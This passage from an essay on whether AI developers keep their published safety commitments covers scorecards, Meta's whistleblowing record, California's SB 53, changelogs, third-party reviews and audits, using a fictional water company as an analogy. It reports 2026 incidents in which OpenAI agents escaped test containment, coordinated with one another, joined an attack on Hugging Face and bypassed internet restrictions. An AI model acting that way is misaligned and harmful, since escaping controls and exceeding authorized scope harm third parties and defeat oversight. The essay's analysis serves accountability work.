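Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had published about itself, so the scores don't show that companies broke almost half of their promises. A 0 could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had kept its work private. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. A company could also earn a 1 by describing work it never did.

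The lowest average, 17 percent, was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies scored 0. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public, so a low score may not reflect weak security, which would be alarming because a thief who copies the weights has the model. Some of the signatories also mostly don't develop models. Meta, which also scored 0, had been publishing the weights of its main models for public download, so it had little to protect from theft.

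The study also has no baseline from before July 2023, so a company that already tested its models gets the same credit as one that started because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues attribute these problems to the commitments, which were often vague and gave the public no way to check them. Two years after the first companies signed, outsiders still could not tell how many promises had been kept.

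### Meta's whistleblowing policy

Whistleblowing policies are easier to check against conduct in one respect, because former employees sometimes speak in public. Meta had shared details of its policy with the Future of Life Institute or published related documents, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Reviewers thought the policy was reasonably good but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticize a company, and for suppressing dissent in other cases.

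Meta's best-known dispute of this kind is with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy. In March 2025, after she published a critical memoir, an arbitrator ordered her to temporarily stop promoting it. The memoir is mostly about how the company's leaders behaved, with little about the safety of AI models.

Meta may not have broken its whistleblowing policy by enforcing a severance contract that forbids public criticism of the company, since the policy can still protect employees who report a danger through approved channels. But an engineer who is worried about a model and has read about the arbitration may not trust that legal distinction. If she keeps quiet, the policy has failed at its purpose, even if Meta has followed it.

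Reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies, though some of the evidence is allegations. Even the companies with the best policies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that their systems work, so employees can find out where to send a complaint but not much about what happens to it.

### Failed tests and costly pauses

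A developer can keep a promise and still cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

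Safety frameworks call for tests of this kind, so OpenAI was carrying out its policy. The test caused the damage because its containment failed. This would have become means–ends decoupling if OpenAI had kept testing in the same way.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got around restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra,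 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Similarly, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These acts are the strongest evidence that developers' safety work is not all symbolic. Idle computers and a missing product cost an AI developer a great deal, whereas an unused incentive plan costs a company nothing. The acts also involve a change in operations, which most studies of ratings do not find.

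The pauses don't establish that the written policies caused the change. They followed embarrassing incidents, and a company whose software has just attacked another company has legal and commercial reasons to stop even without a framework. The accounts come mostly from the developers, who also decide when it's safe to resume. OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to overrule safety advice or to be more cautious than the text requires.

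Neither company waited for its competitors, although both had made their support for a wider pause depend on others stopping too. The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work alone. But a company gives up much less by stopping for a few weeks than by stopping until a hard safety problem is solved, so it remains unclear what either company would do if it faced such a problem.

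## Checks that tie published policies to practice

Most of what outsiders know about the pauses of 2026 comes from the companies that paused. Raters, regulators, hired reviewers and employees could all give a second account. Each sees a different part of a company, and a company can learn to satisfy each of them on paper.

### Changing what earns points

Raters could give more weight to results, which can expose either kind of decoupling. Merrow draws three litres whether its plants ignore the water policy or follow it to no effect. AI developers are harder to rate this way because the most important result, a catastrophe, hasn't happened. Raters have to rely on benchmarks, which a developer can train for, and on records of smaller incidents.

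Incident records are also a flawed check, because a company that looks harder for its mistakes finds more of them. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites. The disclosure followed a review of its models' behaviour, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A scorecard that deducted points for each disclosed incident would penalise companies for conducting such reviews.

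A rater can also ask for evidence that people are carrying out a policy. Merrow earned 30 points for a sentence about monthly meter reviews, although only two of its five plants held them. If the rater gave points in proportion to the number of plants that could produce last month's review, Merrow would get 30 × 2/5 = 12, and it could gain the other 18 only by getting the other three plants to hold reviews. A rater of AI companies could ask when each test for a dangerous ability finished and when staff began using the model.

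Such records reveal policy–practice decoupling, but they don't show whether a review held at every plant saves any water. Managers may also come to treat them as a chore and fill in the form just before the deadline. Even so, somebody could prove that a date on a form is false, which wasn't possible with Merrow's vague sentence.

Zhu recommends that anyone who grades a safety framework state which version they graded and grade it again after each revision. Otherwise a developer could publish firm wording before the grading deadline, soften it a month later and keep its score. Graders would need to save their own copies, because developers can change the text under the same label or address, as they did with nine files in Zhu's collection. Two of those replacements made material changes. Comparing versions shows whether a developer has weakened a promise, but not whether it keeps the promise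 in practice.

### Should companies know the formula?

The claim that a standardized, fully known formula is easier to game rests on a theoretical model, not company data. In the model, from *Executive Compensation with Environmental and Social Performance* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2025), a board pays a manager partly according to a score for social performance.

Suppose a manager at Merrow spends y on saving water. The river benefits by ηy, and the score rises by γy. η and γ differ because the rater's method has errors. The manager knows the method well enough to work out γ before spending, so he spends most where the score is easy to raise, even if the river gains little.

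When raters use different methods, what a company does to raise one score may do little to raise another. If N raters make independent errors with variance σ², the error in their average has variance σ²/N. Four such raters who are each typically off by 10 points have an average that is typically off by 5. A regulator who replaced all four with one official score would make gaming worse unless that score was typically off by less than 5 points. Chaigneau and Sahuguet conclude that harmonizing ESG scores could backfire.

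Their argument depends on the raters' errors being independent. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), which never falls below ρσ² however many raters there are. With ρ = 0.5, the four raters' average is typically off by 7.9 points instead of 5. AI scorecards based on the same published frameworks probably share many errors. Chaigneau and Sahuguet also show that a second score can do harm if it is much noisier than the first and closely correlated with it. They acknowledge that managers could cherry-pick among several measures, but their model leaves this out. Managers in Slager and Gond's study described doing it.

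In the model, having a variety of raters limits what the manager can gain even though he understands every rater's method, so the methods don't have to be secret. The better argument for unpredictable criteria comes from another version of the model, in which the manager can't foresee the errors and the distortion disappears.

If a rater hides its criteria, though, a company can't challenge a mistake, and nobody can tell whether the rater is favouring its clients. Stelling and colleagues, who published their reasoning, argue that one developer's firm commitment is evidence against a rival's claim that such a commitment is impractical. Publishing a formula also does little harm if the only way to earn the points is to save water.

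A rater can publish how it checks companies but keep secret which sites it will check. Suppose two of Merrow's five plants have a bypass pipe, and the rater announces that it will compare the meter with the water bill at two plants chosen on the day. The chance that it misses both pipes is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, so it has a 70 percent chance of catching Merrow, which can't prepare by tidying up one plant. Similarly, a benchmark can publish how it marks answers but keep the questions private, though it needs new questions once the old ones leak.

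### What California requires

A rater can only ask for evidence, while a government can demand it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or started to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must:

- write, publish, carry out and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year
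- publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, including how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
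- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework

Under California's frontier AI law, only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

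The duty to comply makes policy–practice decoupling illegal. It does much less to prevent means–ends decoupling, because the law requires a developer to describe its danger thresholds and safeguards but doesn't specify how strict they must be, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework.

The ban on false statements seems to cover what a developer tells a rater, which could make survey answers more reliable. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an executive who trusts a faulty meter would probably not violate it. That is fair to the executive, but it means the law does little to address structural secrecy. A cautious lawyer might also advise the company to say less about its compliance.

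The law exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests, so outsiders won't see everything the state receives. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test and apparently injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether it qualifies.

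### Enforcement so far

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over that attack by August and served the subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November 2026.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which predate SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping while it assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. This is an accusation of policy–practice decoupling, which no court has yet tested. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

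California Attorney General Rob Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He says there were 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, although a court might find several violations in one incident. The suit would also force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and build secure testing environments. These requirements could matter far more than the money, because a court could later check whether OpenAI had met them.

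State laws may not last, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages states from regulating AI. California is still considering more of them. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state published recommendations on 18 November for safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

### Listing every change

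The European Union's code of practice puts similar duties on the companies that sign it. They must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. When they update a framework, they must record in an attached changelog how and why it changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

Zhu objects that a developer can satisfy either the European or the Californian rule with a general remark, for instance that its safeguards are now less prescriptive. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say which way it goes. Merrow would then have to publish something like this:

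| Old commitment | New commitment | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every meter once a year | Audit every meter once every three years | Weaker |
| Publish water use for each plant | None | Removed |
| None | Report any bypass pipe within a week | Added |

A little evidence suggests that such lists would help. In the eight revisions for which Zhu could measure silent changes, developers that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unclear (a rank correlation of −0.58). The correlation with the length of the explanation was weaker (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to establish either figure. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but its written summaries did not clearly identify two of them.

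Readers can still miss a weakened commitment in a marked-up copy with dozens of punctuation fixes, and the markup doesn't show whether a change makes a promise stronger or weaker. Zhu therefore warns that developers could meet the duty in form alone. Developers would also have to keep the old texts online. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

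A list of changes doesn't record conduct, so it can't reveal either kind of decoupling by itself, but an inspector can use it to check which promise applied on which date. However, a developer that must announce each time it weakens a promise might make fewer firm promises to begin with.

### Letting reviewers inside

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent reviewer assess whether a developer follows its own framework. They distinguish four kinds of information the reviewer could use:

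| Kind | At an AI developer | At Merrow |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public documents and organization charts | The water policy |
| Procedural | Internal reports and system documentation | The instructions for meter reviews |
| Operational | Interviews with staff | What plant managers say they do |
| Technical | Monitoring systems and code | The meters and pipes |

A reviewer who stops at the first row would learn only that Merrow has a policy, which the rater already knew. The reviewer is most likely to find the bypass pipe by continuing to the last row.

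Homewood and colleagues suggest versions of the review that range from minimal to demanding. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm looks at structural information, the company announces that a review took place, and the company doesn't delay any decisions until the result is in. This might be a sensible first step for a nervous company, but it would also be close to a pure formality, especially if companies earned scorecard points for having had a review. In the most demanding version, the reviewer sees all four kinds of information every year, the public gets a summary, and the company delays some actions until it complies in key areas.

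Even a thorough compliance review catches only policy–practice decoupling. Whether the framework would keep risks acceptable is a question for a separate adequacy review.

Finding a good reviewer is also hard. The big accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews but know little about advanced AI, while evaluators such as METR know AI but not compliance reviews, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them. (At least one of the paper's authors worked at METR.) A reviewer who wants to be hired again, or who sells the developer other services, has a reason to be lenient. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or because a delayed release would cost them money. Developers have a fair reason to limit access, since reviewers can leak secrets. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and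 2020.

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews. Legislators have begun to consider requiring outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 does not require them, although an earlier bill that the governor vetoed would have. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who sponsored both California bills, expects audits could return under the next governor.

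An annual auditor arrives after most decisions have been made, but an outside evaluator who works at the company all year could notice that staff had started using a model before its tests were complete. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him.

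By mid-November neither company appeared to have published the terms on which these evaluators would work, and how much the pledges achieve will depend on those terms. An evaluator whom the company chooses and pays, and who needs its permission to publish, can't do much if the company disagrees. An evaluator who has worked alongside the engineers for a year may also find it awkward to question their work, which is how Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence begins.

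### Protecting employees who report problems

Employees already have access to a developer's internal practices. SB 53 requires large developers to provide anonymous reporting lines, and it bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows in court that the company probably broke these rules, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The court may also award the employee's legal fees.

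These rules protect reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. They don't mention journalists or raters, so an engineer who contacted the Future of Life Institute about a broken promise couldn't count on being protected.

Whistleblowers are best placed to expose deliberate decoupling, because someone inside the company knows about it. An employee at Merrow could report an order not to apply the water policy, but no one there could report the bypass pipe as a breach, because no one person knows about both the pipe and the policy. A reporting line also becomes a formality if no one investigates the complaints.

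### Rituals of verification

Michael Power, an accounting professor, doubted that more auditing would solve problems like these. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors can't inspect everything, so they increasingly checked whether an organization had a good system for checking itself. The organization could then build a system that produced tidy records, and the audit would reassure the public even though nobody had looked closely at the work. Power warned that an organization could keep the audit separate from its real work, or that the audit could take over the work, with staff spending their time on whatever they could document.

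In September 2026, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that holds their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers an external auditor. An auditor could confirm that every control exists without learning whether any of them would stop an agent from escaping.

But audits differ in what the auditor can see, who pays and what happens after a bad result, and these differences can affect how truthful they are. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly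 chosen group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

The Gujarat plants had reason to care about honest audits because a regulator could punish them, whereas Responsible Care had no explicit penalties. AI developers could accept similar conditions. A regulator could assign the auditor, developers could pay for audits through a common fund, and a failed audit could delay a release.

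The Gujarat auditors measured pollution against a legal limit, and a second person could check their readings by putting a probe into the same chimney. Changing the rules for auditors cannot make that kind of check possible. An AI auditor can establish in much the same way whether a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model, but nobody yet has an equivalent way to check whether passing the test means that the model is safe.
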